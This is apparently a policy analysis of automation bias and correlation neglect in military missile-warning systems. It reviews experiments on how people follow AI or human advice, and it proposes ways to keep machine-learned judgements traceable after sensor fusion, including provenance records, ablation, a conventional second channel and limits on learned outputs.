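| 75 metres, box only | 18% | 38% |
| 75 metres, box and dots | 33% | 37% |

When soldiers saw only the box, they were cautious about calling anyone an enemy, which Gardony and colleagues attribute to training to avoid friendly fire. The estimates removed that caution for distant figures, whether shown as a bar or as dots. The samples are small and the uncertainty ranges for 18 and 33 per cent overlap, so the size of the change is doubtful. Even so, the soldiers seem to have relied on the software most at the distance where figures were hardest to see and where its estimates were least accurate. A commander with a faint radar track and a probability from a classifier would be in a similar position.

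*Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* (2025) compares two ways of showing uncertainty on a shared military map. One used permanent labels beside each target, and the other used dots that gave the probability only when the user moved a pointer over them. It reports that users understood the situation better with the permanent labels, because they didn't have to look for the numbers. The test had few users and only two designs. The soldiers in virtual reality also had the probabilities in plain view, but they did not become more accurate.

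### Advice from a human or an AI

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger experiment, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Each participant saw ten partly hidden aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to judge whether each one belonged to their own country or an adversary. After answering, they usually received a recommendation attributed to a "human analyst" or an "AI algorithm" and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained for the task or as still in testing.

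People changed their answers most often after advice from the human when the adviser was described as extensively tested, but more often after advice from the AI when the adviser was described as still in testing. The description had a small effect, raising the share of changed answers after AI advice by about 1.7 percentage points, compared with an average of 23 per cent across all advice.

The people who paid attention to the description were mostly those who could do the task without help. Participants with a perfect score in practice changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time when the AI was described as well tested and 16 per cent when it was described as still in testing. Those who had done badly in practice changed their answers about equally often for both. The predicted rate of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, rose to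 a peak of 25 per cent for people with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most.

Horowitz and Kahn assigned correct and incorrect recommendations at random, so advisers described as "extensively tested" were wrong about half the time, as were the others. The experiment shows how people respond to a description of a source, but not whether an accurate description would improve their decisions.

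In May 2025 researchers repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had also attended university. The table covers AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide.

| | Cadets | Public |
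|---|---|---|
| Rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to follow wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch to follow correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The percentages are shares of all rounds, including those in which the advice made the error impossible. Kahn and colleagues estimate that, when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8 per cent of the time and the public 18 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill. Military training could explain the difference, but the researchers do not claim to have proved that.

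The 229 cases in the last row probably include many cadets who already had the right answer, saw that the AI agreed and kept it. If so, the true rate of undue dismissal is unknown, and the row is weaker evidence of algorithm aversion than the paper suggests. The paper describes limiting the analysis to rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, but the table has almost as many rounds as it would without that limit. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and a four-in-nine chance of AI advice, there should have been about 524 rounds with AI advice before any filtering, and the table has 516.

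More encouragingly, the cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still in testing. Whether it was described as a human or an AI made almost no difference. This suggests that a program's test record would be more useful to officers on a warning display than a tag that only marks its output as AI.

Experiments with written material also give reasons to doubt that a bare AI tag helps people weigh a source correctly. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) showed people the same AI-written advice with different labels. An "expert" label raised its quality rating by 0.47 standard deviations compared with no label. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that an AI label can lower credibility but has little effect on other judgements. In *Labeling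 Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy and found it about equally persuasive whether the label named an AI, named a human expert or was missing.

So people may rate a source as less credible when asked about it and still accept its conclusion. These were opinions about money and policy, with nothing at stake, and an officer judging a launch has other evidence to check. Even so, a commander who says a learned classifier is doubtful may not have discounted its output.

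### When several sources share one model

Officers who weigh each source correctly can still double count evidence when the sources overlap, just as software can. Researchers call this correlation neglect. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, measured it by paying people to estimate unknown quantities from several messages. One group received independent messages, while another received messages that overlapped because several of them already included the same signal.

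The researchers scored the answers on a scale where 0 means a person allowed fully for the overlap and 1 means the person ignored it. The median was 0.68 for the 47 people who saw overlapping messages and 0.05 for the 47 who saw independent ones. Higher payments hardly helped, as the median was still 0.65 in a version where average earnings for the overlapping task rose from about 10 to 19 euros.

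*Example – four estimates of an attack*

An upstream program estimates that 40 missiles are on their way. Three stations each estimate 20 from their own data but average that with the program's estimate before reporting. The display shows 40, 30, 30 and 30.

An officer who treats these as four independent estimates will take their average, 32.5. The correct approach is to recover each station's own estimate, which is twice 30 minus 40, or 20, and then average 40, 20, 20 and 20 to get 25. An officer with the median score of 0.68 would settle on about 30.

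The arithmetic is easy, and most participants could have done it. In a simpler version of the task, the median score of Enke and Zimmermann's participants was 0, although scores varied widely. The main difficulty was noticing that a correction was necessary. Drawing people's attention to the overlap and the underlying independent signals had large effects on their beliefs, according to the abstract of *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*. However, the officer in the example could not make the correction from the display alone, because it does not show that the stations averaged their estimates or which program they used. A longer list of sources could then make the problem worse by adding apparent agreement.

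People respond to apparent agreement among machines. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, ran online experiments with 348 people who made yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend. Participants answered, read advice from AI advisers and answered again. In the main comparison, each participant had one, three or five advisers. Small panels improved accuracy over a single adviser, but larger ones brought no further gain. When the advisers largely agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement confused people.

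The advisers in that experiment were closely related. All were decision trees, simple programs that sort cases by a series of questions, and Tsuchiya and Baba trained all the trees for a task on the same 500 cases. They chose trees that were each right 70 per cent of the time but differed on individual cases, and presented them as separate advisers. They did not test whether people would have relied on the trees less after learning about the shared training, which would be the most relevant comparison for a warning display.

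Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that a unanimous panel looks the same whether its members are all right or all wrong. Suppose three sources are each right 80 per cent of the time on a question with two equally likely answers. If their errors are independent, a unanimous answer is right 98.5 per cent of the time. If all three pass on the output of one model, they are always unanimous and right only 80 per cent of the time.

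Occasional disagreement is therefore a good sign. Five independent sources that are each right 90 per cent of the time would all agree on only about 59 per cent of events. If they agreed on 20 events in a row, an officer should suspect a common source, although the events could also have been easy to judge. The majority can also be reliable when sources disagree. With 20 independent advisers of the same accuracy, Sasahara and colleagues calculate that at least two will be on each side 61 per cent of the time, while the majority is right more than 99.999 per cent of the time. The participants confused by a split panel may have been disregarding useful evidence.

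An officer and the software can also base their judgments on some of the same evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a mathematical model of a person who treats an AI's signal and their own as independent when the two signals rely partly on the same evidence. The person's judgment suffers both because the AI adds less new information than it seems to and because the person counts the shared evidence twice. In a warning centre, this could happen when an officer thinks a bright spot resembles a plume, then becomes more confident because a classifier that examined the same pixels agrees.

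One way to avoid this is to keep the judgements apart. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares showing people an AI's advice with a procedure in which a person and an AI judge separately and a second person settles any disagreement. The procedure with separate judgements was more accurate. A calculation with the paper's formulas shows why. Suppose people are right 70 per cent of the time and the AI 80 per cent, with independent errors. Suppose also that when the AI disagrees with them, advised people accept half of its correct advice and a fifth of its wrong advice. They are then right 79 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the AI alone, while the procedure with separate judgements is right 83 per cent of the time.

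Advised people would reach 83 per cent if they accepted 70 per cent of the correct advice and only 30 per cent of the wrong advice. To do this, they would have to tell good advice from bad as well as an independent judge could tell a launch from a false alarm. A second officer whose screen shows the output of the same classifier is not an independent judge, so the calculated benefit would not apply.

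### The Patriot incidents of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down friendly aircraft in two incidents, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures, citing John Hawley's *Patriot Wars* and a British investigation into the loss of a Royal Air Force Tornado. An automated decision aid made an error, and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings helped turn that error into an accident. Knowing the source of a judgement would help with some of these failures more than others.

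Patriot's software has to distinguish aircraft from ballistic missiles and from missiles that home in on radars. If it classifies a friendly aircraft as a missile, a crew that sees only the word "missile" has no particular reason to suspect the error. A source label could be useful in this case, provided that the crew also knows which objects the software tends to confuse.

A separate system, called identification friend or foe, sends a radio query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer. This adds information that the radar track does not contain, but when the system fails, the crew gets no answer, just as it would from an enemy. If friendly aircraft answer 99 per cent of queries and enemies never do, silence multiplies the odds that an aircraft is an enemy by 100. If a fault means that friendly aircraft answer only 80 per cent, silence multiplies those odds by only 5. The crew would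 need to know that the query system was working badly, or get the aircraft's identity from someone else, because naming the classifier would not restore the missing answer.

Reliance, by contrast, concerns what people do with the output. If a unit normally leaves the system on its automated settings, a crew member may see the source and understand its weaknesses but still have little opportunity to intervene. Similarly, when procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, Kahn and colleagues would attribute the resulting errors to decisions high in the organisation rather than to an individual operator's bias.

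The loss of Iran Air Flight 655 is the usual counterexample. Kahn and colleagues write that the Aegis system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this. Fogarty's findings support the slightly narrower claim that the system's data about the aircraft were correct. In either account, people under stress dismissed correct information from a machine. A warning label that made officers more suspicious of software in general might have helped the Patriot crews, but it would not have helped the passengers on Flight 655.

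### From test subjects to warning crews

Warning crews have training and experience that students and members of the public lack. They know what sunlight on clouds looks like in their own data, and they can telephone the sensor site. The West Point results suggest that such differences matter. But the cadets averaged about 23 years old, had not yet served as officers, and identified aircraft from drawings of wings and tails, so their low rate of following wrong advice can't be used as an estimate for a squadron at Buckley.

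Serving personnel are closer in background, but studies of them are usually small. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* tested 12 soldiers in live firing with an identification aid that was right either always or 60 per cent of the time. *Leading the Convoy* examined what 29 members of special operations forces and 126 undergraduates did when a human and an automated aid disagreed. If one soldier in ten is prone to a certain error, a group of 12 has a 28 per cent chance of including nobody who is.

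Advice in the aircraft experiments was wrong about half the time, but a classifier in a warning centre could be right on thousands of routine events before it made a serious mistake. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation bias errors when an aid is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. The experiments may therefore understate how much a crew would rely on an accurate program. If a program raised many false alarms, as the SBIRS software did, crews might instead come to dismiss correct alerts too quickly.

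The aircraft experiments also differed from missile warning in requiring people to commit to a judgment before they saw any advice, which gave them an opinion to defend. On a warning display, the software's label usually arrives with the event, so the officer may never form a separate opinion. The experiments also could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because a machine raised no alert. This could happen if the Space Force's filter discarded a real launch.

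Most of these experiments also tested people working alone, with little at stake. An attack assessment passes through several command posts, where a colleague may catch a mistake or a senior officer's confidence may spread it. Kahn and colleagues suggest laboratory experiments with teams, which could test some of this. But participants would not believe that millions of people may die within minutes, and the results would only show how people behave on average. The decision after a real warning would depend on a few individuals, including a president who may have had very little practice.

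## Ways to keep learned judgments identifiable after fusion

Designers could keep a learned program's contribution visible in four main ways. They could attach a record of sources to each track, recompute the assessment without the program, run a second set of programs with no learned components, or limit what a learned output may do. No public test of any of these methods in a missile warning or missile defence system is known. The closest evidence comes from air traffic control, nuclear test monitoring and some mathematical work.

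| Method | What it reveals | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source records | Which sensors and program versions contributed | Every supplier has to fill in the same record | The record is wrong, out of date or gone |
| Recomputing without a component | How far the result depends on that component | Stored inputs and repeated calculations | Two overlapping components can each look unnecessary |
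| A channel without learned components | Whether conventional programs reach the same result | A second set of software to maintain | Both channels start from the same mistaken detection |
| Limits on authority | Whether other evidence supports a high confidence level | Later warnings, and perhaps missed ones | Officers pass on the learned output as their own judgement |

### Source records on fused tracks

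Air traffic control systems also merge data from several radars and the position reports that aircraft broadcast into one track per aircraft. *Asterix category 062* (2025) defines a message format for these fused tracks, which can include the age of the last measurement used from each type of sensor. *Asterix expansion 062* (2023) adds a list of the contributing sensors, with each sensor's own number for the track and the kind of detection it made. An engineer can use this list to trace a fused track back to the original sensor tracks.

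A warning system could borrow much of this. The ages would be useful because a satellite loses a missile when the engines stop, so a track marked "satellite and radar" may have had no new satellite data for several minutes. Most of the age fields can't record more than 63.75 seconds, so a missile version would need a longer counter. The air traffic format also has a flag for simulated tracks, which would have been useful in November 1979, when test data appeared on NORAD's live display. Another flag marks tracks that the system created or updated from a flight plan because it had no surveillance data. A similar flag could distinguish missiles that a sensor is measuring from those whose positions the software is only predicting.

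These fields describe sensors and data rather than the programs that interpreted them. Military formats may go a little further. The NATO (2014) tracking standard includes a "Lineage Class", apparently for recording where a track came from. NATO issued a newer edition in March 2022. Lattice, software from the American defence company Anduril, shows objects from many sensors on one map. According to Anduril's *Entities overview*, every object must carry the name of the integration, or software connection, that created it. That name alone does not identify the version of a classifier.

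Ceruti, Ashenfelter and colleagues (2006) report in *Pedigree information for enhanced situation and threat assessment* that as early as November 2005, a US Navy research workshop listed the management of "pedigree" (information about where data came from) among the parts of threat assessment that needed improvement.

The simplest addition would be a mark that reads "AI used", but it would be informative only while few tracks carried it. Suppose half of all sensor tracks have passed through a learned program, and a fused track is marked if any of its sources is marked. If the sources are independent in this respect, 75 per cent of tracks fused from two sources will carry the mark, as will 94 per cent of those fused from four. Once learned detectors are standard at every ground station, nearly all tracks will carry the mark, whether true or false, and its likelihood ratio will be about 1.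 The mark also would not help a commander who had just heard that a particular classifier was faulty, because the affected tracks would look like all the others.

A useful record has to be more specific.

*Example – a record that reveals two connections*

A display shows one missile, with infrared and radar both marked as confirmed. The record attached to the track has these entries.

| | Satellite report | Radar report |
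|---|---|---|
| Local track number | 0417 | 88 |
| Detection | Learned detector, version 6.2 | Fixed threshold |
| Classification | Learned classifier A, version 2.4 | Learned classifier B, version 1.9 |
| Training data for the classifier | Simulator C | Simulator C |
| Cue received | None | From satellite track 0417 |

The two reports are not independent, because the satellite cued the radar and both classifiers learned from the same simulator. A list of sensors would not have shown either connection.

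Such a record takes up little space. If every program version had a four-byte number, a track that had passed through ten programs would need 40 more bytes. Getting every supplier to fill it in is harder, especially when satellites from several companies contribute to one track. In the design by Draves and colleagues, each sensor sends its measurements with its own track identifier and keeps updating that track until it ends. A record created at the sensor could stay connected to the measurements in the same way.

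Records can fail even if everyone uses them. In March 1980, the Australian ground station sent out simulated data with the wrong mark. A record can also disappear before anyone needs it. Lattice deletes an object when its expiry time passes, which in Anduril's example of an aircraft track is five minutes after creation, so an investigator would need a separate archive. *Provenance Threat Modeling* (Hambolu, Yu and Oakley, 2017) examines the security of such records and proposes ways to protect their integrity and confidentiality. An attacker who changed the version numbers could send investigators to the wrong program. A digital signature would expose that change, but not a version number that was already wrong when someone entered it.

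### Recomputing the assessment without a component

Even a perfect record does not show how much each program affected the result. Ablation estimates this by recomputing the result with one input or component removed.

*Example – two reports that overlap*

Evidence can be scored in powers of ten, so that a likelihood ratio of 10,000 scores 4. In this example, a satellite report alone scores 4 and a radar report alone scores 3. Together they score 5 instead of 7 because they overlap. The prior odds of an attack are 1 to 1,000,000, or −6.

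| Reports used | Evidence | Odds of an attack | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 5 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| Satellite only | 4 | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| Radar only | 3 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |

Removing the satellite report lowers the evidence from 5 to 3, so ablation assigns the satellite a credit of 2. Removing the radar report instead lowers it from 5 to 4, so the radar's credit is 1. The credits add up to 3, not 5, because neither includes the evidence that both reports supply.

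Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the whole 5 between the satellite and the radar. The inputs are added one at a time, and each input's share is the average of what it adds across every possible order. If the satellite comes first, it adds 4 and the radar adds 1. If the radar comes first, it adds 3 and the satellite adds 2. The satellite's average is (4 + 2) ÷ 2 = 3, and the radar's is (1 + 3) ÷ 2 = 2.

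Ablation is a better guide than the Shapley value when a commander has just learned that the radar report is worthless. Removing the report lowers the evidence to 4 and the probability of an attack to 1 per cent. Subtracting the radar's Shapley value instead would give evidence of 3 and a probability of 0.1 per cent, ten times too low.

Shapley values are more useful for dividing credit over many events, for instance to find which programs a network relies on most. *Sensor Importance towards Observability Degree via Shapley Values* (2025) uses them this way to calculate how much each sensor contributes to determining a system's state, which designers can do long before a crisis.

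The next table compares the two methods when the reports are related in other ways. The last row shows the network from the earlier example that had learned to detect a pattern in both sensors at once.

| Relationship | Satellite alone | Radar alone | Together | Ablation credits | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4 | 3 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 3 |
| Overlapping | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 and 1 | 3 and 2 |
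| Same evidence twice | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 and 0 | 2 and 2 |
| Evidence from the combination | 2 | 1 | 7 | 6 and 5 | 4 and 3 |

The third row shows the most dangerous case for ablation. An officer could remove each report in turn, see no change, and conclude that neither mattered, although the whole warning depends on them. Engineers can guard against this by also removing reports in groups, such as those from every program trained on the same simulator. They would need the source records to know which programs to group.

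For N inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (N − |S| − 1)! ÷ N!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, including the empty set. |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v is the evidence a set provides. With two inputs, both weights are one half, as in the example.

Computing exact Shapley values requires running the model on every combination of inputs, and each additional input doubles the number of combinations. Ten inputs have 1,024 combinations and 20 have 1,048,576. An ablation that removes 20 inputs one at a time takes 21 runs, including one with every input present. If a run takes a hundredth of a second on one processor, the exact Shapley values for 20 inputs take almost three hours and the ablation takes about a fifth of a second. More processors would shorten the calculation, as would estimating the values from a random sample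 of the orders in which inputs can be added.

Developers would also have to train a separate classifier for roughly every combination of sensors in practice, as Fang and Blum (2026) note in *Statistical Analysis of using the Shapley Value for Sensor Anomaly Localization*. The paper compares two ways to find a sensor that is supplying false data: a test based on Shapley values and a simpler test of each sensor alone. It proves that the two tests give identical results when the sensors are independent. For pairs of correlated sensors in which an attacker shifts the readings of only one, the Shapley test was better when the correlation was close to +1 and worse when it was close to −1. These results assume ideal classifiers, so even under good conditions the extra calculation does not reliably improve detection.

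Engineers also have to decide what, if anything, replaces a learned component when they remove it to measure its contribution. If they remove the classifier that interprets the satellite data and put nothing in its place, the satellite report disappears too. Suppose that replacing the classifier with a fixed brightness threshold would lower the total evidence from 5 to 4.5. The classifier then adds only 0.5 over the threshold, although removing the satellite report altogether would lower the total by 2. Both figures are correct, but an officer who confused them would misjudge either the classifier or the satellite.

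The recalculation must also start at the first step that used the removed source. If engineers delete the satellite report but keep a radar report that depended on the satellite's cue, the satellite still affects the result. They have to rerun the radar software without the cue and then repeat the track matching, which may change the missile count.

### A second channel without learned components

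A warning centre could instead run conventional programs continuously alongside the learned ones and show officers where the results differ. The command posts' separate computations in June 1980 provided a partial check of this kind.

A modern example comes from the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna, which uses seismic, underwater and low-frequency sound sensors to detect nuclear explosions. Its data centre has two programs for grouping detections from different stations into events. Global Association (GA) is the older, conventional program, while NET-VISA uses probabilities learned from events that analysts have already reviewed. Since 2018, analysts have reviewed GA's list first and then looked at additional events that NET-VISA proposes.

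*The machine-learning tool NET-VISA from cradle to adulthood* (Le Bras, Arora and colleagues, 2019) compared the lists with 292 events from 2013 that seismologists had confirmed separately.

| List | Events found | Average location error |
|---|---|---|
| GA | 99 (34%) | 81 km |
| NET-VISA | 135 (46%) | 98 km |
| Analysts' bulletin | 126 (43%) | 21 km |

NET-VISA found more events than GA but located them less accurately. Finding harder events doesn't fully explain the difference, because for the 93 events on all three lists, NET-VISA's average error was 90 kilometres and GA's was 75.

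Le Bras and colleagues also chart the origins of the events in the published bulletin, using an identifier that stays with each event. The CTBTO can therefore measure what its learned program contributes even after analysts revise the results.

In *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA*, Ali, Qorbani and colleagues compared the 1,200 days after analysts began using NET-VISA with two earlier periods of the same length. They found 4.6 per cent more events in the analysts' fullest bulletin, or about seven more a day. The comparison cannot exclude every other cause, but a rise in earthquakes is an unlikely explanation because GA's own list shrank slightly in the later period.

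The two programs work from the same detections, so if the software at a station misses a signal, neither program receives it. NET-VISA found at least 93 of the 99 events that GA found, and 46 per cent of all the events. Some of this agreement arises because large events are easy for any program to find, but two programs that agree so often provide much less confirmation than two independent ones. NET-VISA also learns from bulletins that analysts built partly from GA's list, so it could learn some of GA's errors.

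In a missile warning system, the value of the second channel depends on where it separates from the learned one:

- If it starts from the raw sensor data, it can expose an error in any learned program. This is also the most expensive arrangement, because it needs its own software for detection, matching and classification.
- If it starts from the learned program's detections, it can still expose a wrong classification or a wrong match. It cannot recover a launch that the learned detector missed, and it may accept a sunlit cloud that the detector reported as a plume.
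- If it starts from fused tracks, it can check little more than the final classification.

If a learned satellite program cues a conventional radar program, the radar's report depends on a learned component even though the radar channel contains none. To keep the satellite and radar channels separate, the radar program would also have to produce a result without the cue, but without it the program might detect a faint missile later or not at all.

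Showing every disagreement could also overwhelm the crew. A second channel without the Space Force's false-track filter would keep the tracks the filter is meant to discard. The channels would then disagree about seven times an hour, and the crew would have most of its old workload back. CTBTO analysts can handle long lists because they have about two days to produce their bulletin. A warning centre would have to limit the display to disagreements that change the assessment, such as those over the number of missiles or the confidence level.

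A few fixed rules would be cheaper than a complete second channel. *A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems* (2020) builds such rules into fusion software for vehicles. Some check a single sensor or compare several, using information such as each sensor's field of view. Others check whether the fused objects behave as expected. A similar rule for missile warning could flag any missile that should be within a radar's coverage but is missing from its data. Officers used this reasoning to reject the false attack warnings of 1979 and 1980.

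Air traffic systems already report some disagreements. *Asterix category 062* includes flags for altitudes that differ between radar and other sources, for aircraft position broadcasts that conflict with other surveillance data, and for tracks that may be false. The controller's screen also marks tracks with certain duplicate codes or flight plans. But each control centre decides whether to display the flag for a possible false track, so the controller may not see a disagreement that the software has found.

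### Limits on what a learned output may do

A second channel is of little use if officers act on the learned result before anyone compares the two channels. Designers could therefore let a learned output trigger a human review but require a conventional program's result or other separate evidence before officers raise the confidence level. After the 1980 alarms, Strategic Air Command placed a similar restriction on alerting bomber crews.

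The classifier need not request many reviews. One that flagged 99 per cent of launches and 1 per cent of other events would request review of about 70 of the satellite crews' 6,500 monthly events, or two or three a day. About 65 of those 70 requests would be false alarms.

The more serious cost would come in a real attack.

*Example – attacks that only the learned program detects*

Conventional programs would detect 95 of every 100 attacks in time for a decision, and learned programs would detect four of the other five. If learned outputs can raise the confidence level, the commander receives a confident warning for 99 of the 100 attacks.

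Under the restriction, those four cases depend on human reviewers. If the reviewers find enough separate evidence in three of them, the commander receives a confident warning in 98 cases, and one more attack occurs without a confident warning.

The restriction can also delay warnings that eventually arrive. In the timeline based on Marsh's figures, a president facing a submarine-launched missile had between zero and three minutes to decide, so a one-minute review would take at least a third of that time. The delay could be worst for dim hypersonic missiles, which conventional programs may have the most trouble detecting.

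Designers could reduce the delay by letting a learned output trigger steps that are easy to reverse, such as calling a first conference or pointing a radar at a new area, without changing the confidence level. Preparing bombers for take-off is a less clear case because an adversary may notice and respond.

It is hard to judge whether the restriction does more good than harm. A warning centre can count the false alarms the restriction prevents in peacetime, but can only estimate from simulations how many attacks the restriction would cause it to miss.

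The restriction also fails if the review is only a formality. If an officer sees the classifier's label, looks briefly at the same pixels and agrees, the learned program has in effect raised the confidence level. The system should record which evidence the reviewer used and not count the review as a separate source if that evidence came from the same program.

Programs that remove information need another limit. A learned filter could move doubtful tracks to a second list instead of deleting them, so that officers could recover a track if other evidence pointed to a launch. Checking a random 5 per cent of the tracks that the Space Force's filter discards would add about nine tracks a day to the crews' work. This would reveal a common error, but it would have only a 5 per cent chance of catching any single launch that the filter wrongly discarded.

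Limits tend to loosen over time. In July 2017 CTBTO analysts examined NET-VISA's results but did not use them in the published bulletin, and in January 2018 they began using them systematically. *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* (Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues, 2025) reports that by September 2025 the data centre was adding the program's events to its standard event lists. Le Bras and colleagues had named full replacement of GA as the next step, and Ali and colleagues recommended that analysts review NET-VISA's list first.

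It makes sense to give a program more authority as it proves itself, and NET-VISA has had thousands of real events to prove itself on. But if the CTBTO retires GA, it will lose the comparison that showed how well NET-VISA performed. A missile warning program could have a long record on test launches and false alarms but none on attacks. Le Bras and colleagues planned artificial tests for unusual cases, such as an explosion close to a large series of aftershocks. A warning centre could similarly insert simulated launches into recorded data from a day with many false tracks, using a system kept apart from the live one.

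### A display that fits the time available

A source record, ablation and a conventional channel could together show a duty officer, in a few lines, which sensors and methods contributed and how much the result depended on each.

*Example – a display for one missile*

The top line shows a 9 per cent probability of an attack. A short table below it uses the overlapping reports from the earlier example.

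| Sensor | Method | Last measurement | Probability without this report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared satellite | Learned classifier A, version 2.4 | 4 minutes ago | 0.1% |
| Ground radar, with a cue from the satellite | Learned classifier B, version 1.9 | 2 seconds ago | 1% |

Two further lines read "Both classifiers trained on simulator C" and "Conventional programs only: 0.3%".

An officer who has heard that classifier A is unreliable can see at once that the probability would fall to 0.1 per cent without the satellite report. The note about the simulator gives the officer a reason not to treat the radar as full confirmation. The last line shows that conventional programs find some evidence of an attack, but much less.

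The system would have to calculate how much each component affected the assessment before anyone asked. With ten components, ablation takes eleven runs, one with every component and one with each removed in turn. That is about a tenth of a second if each run takes a hundredth of a second. The Defense Innovation Unit's call for bids allows up to five seconds to display new data, so there would also be time to test removing a few groups of related programs. Shapley values would take longer and are less useful at this point, so they can be calculated during the investigation afterwards.

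Marsh allowed the commander of NORAD 30 seconds for an assessment, enough to read perhaps 100 words. The first screen should therefore leave out training data, error rates and rejected matches, but make them available on request. The president would probably hear only a sentence or two by telephone, such as "The warning depends mainly on the satellite. Without it, the probability falls from 9 per cent to 0.1 per cent."

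In a large attack, nobody could read a separate table for each missile. The display might show that the learned programs count 200 missiles and the conventional ones 150, and mark the other 50 on the map. If one network has processed all the data and the system cannot meaningfully remove a sensor, the last column should read "not available", because a blank could suggest that the sensor made no difference.

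No known public experiment has tested a display like this with missile warning crews. The closest findings, such as the benefit of pointing out that messages overlap, come from people doing much simpler tasks. Researchers could test the display in a simulator by replaying real false alarms and simulated attacks, and giving one classifier a hidden fault in some of them. They would tell the crew about the fault partway through and measure how quickly officers discounted the affected reports. They would also have to count how often officers dismissed a simulated attack because the display made them doubt a source that was working correctly.
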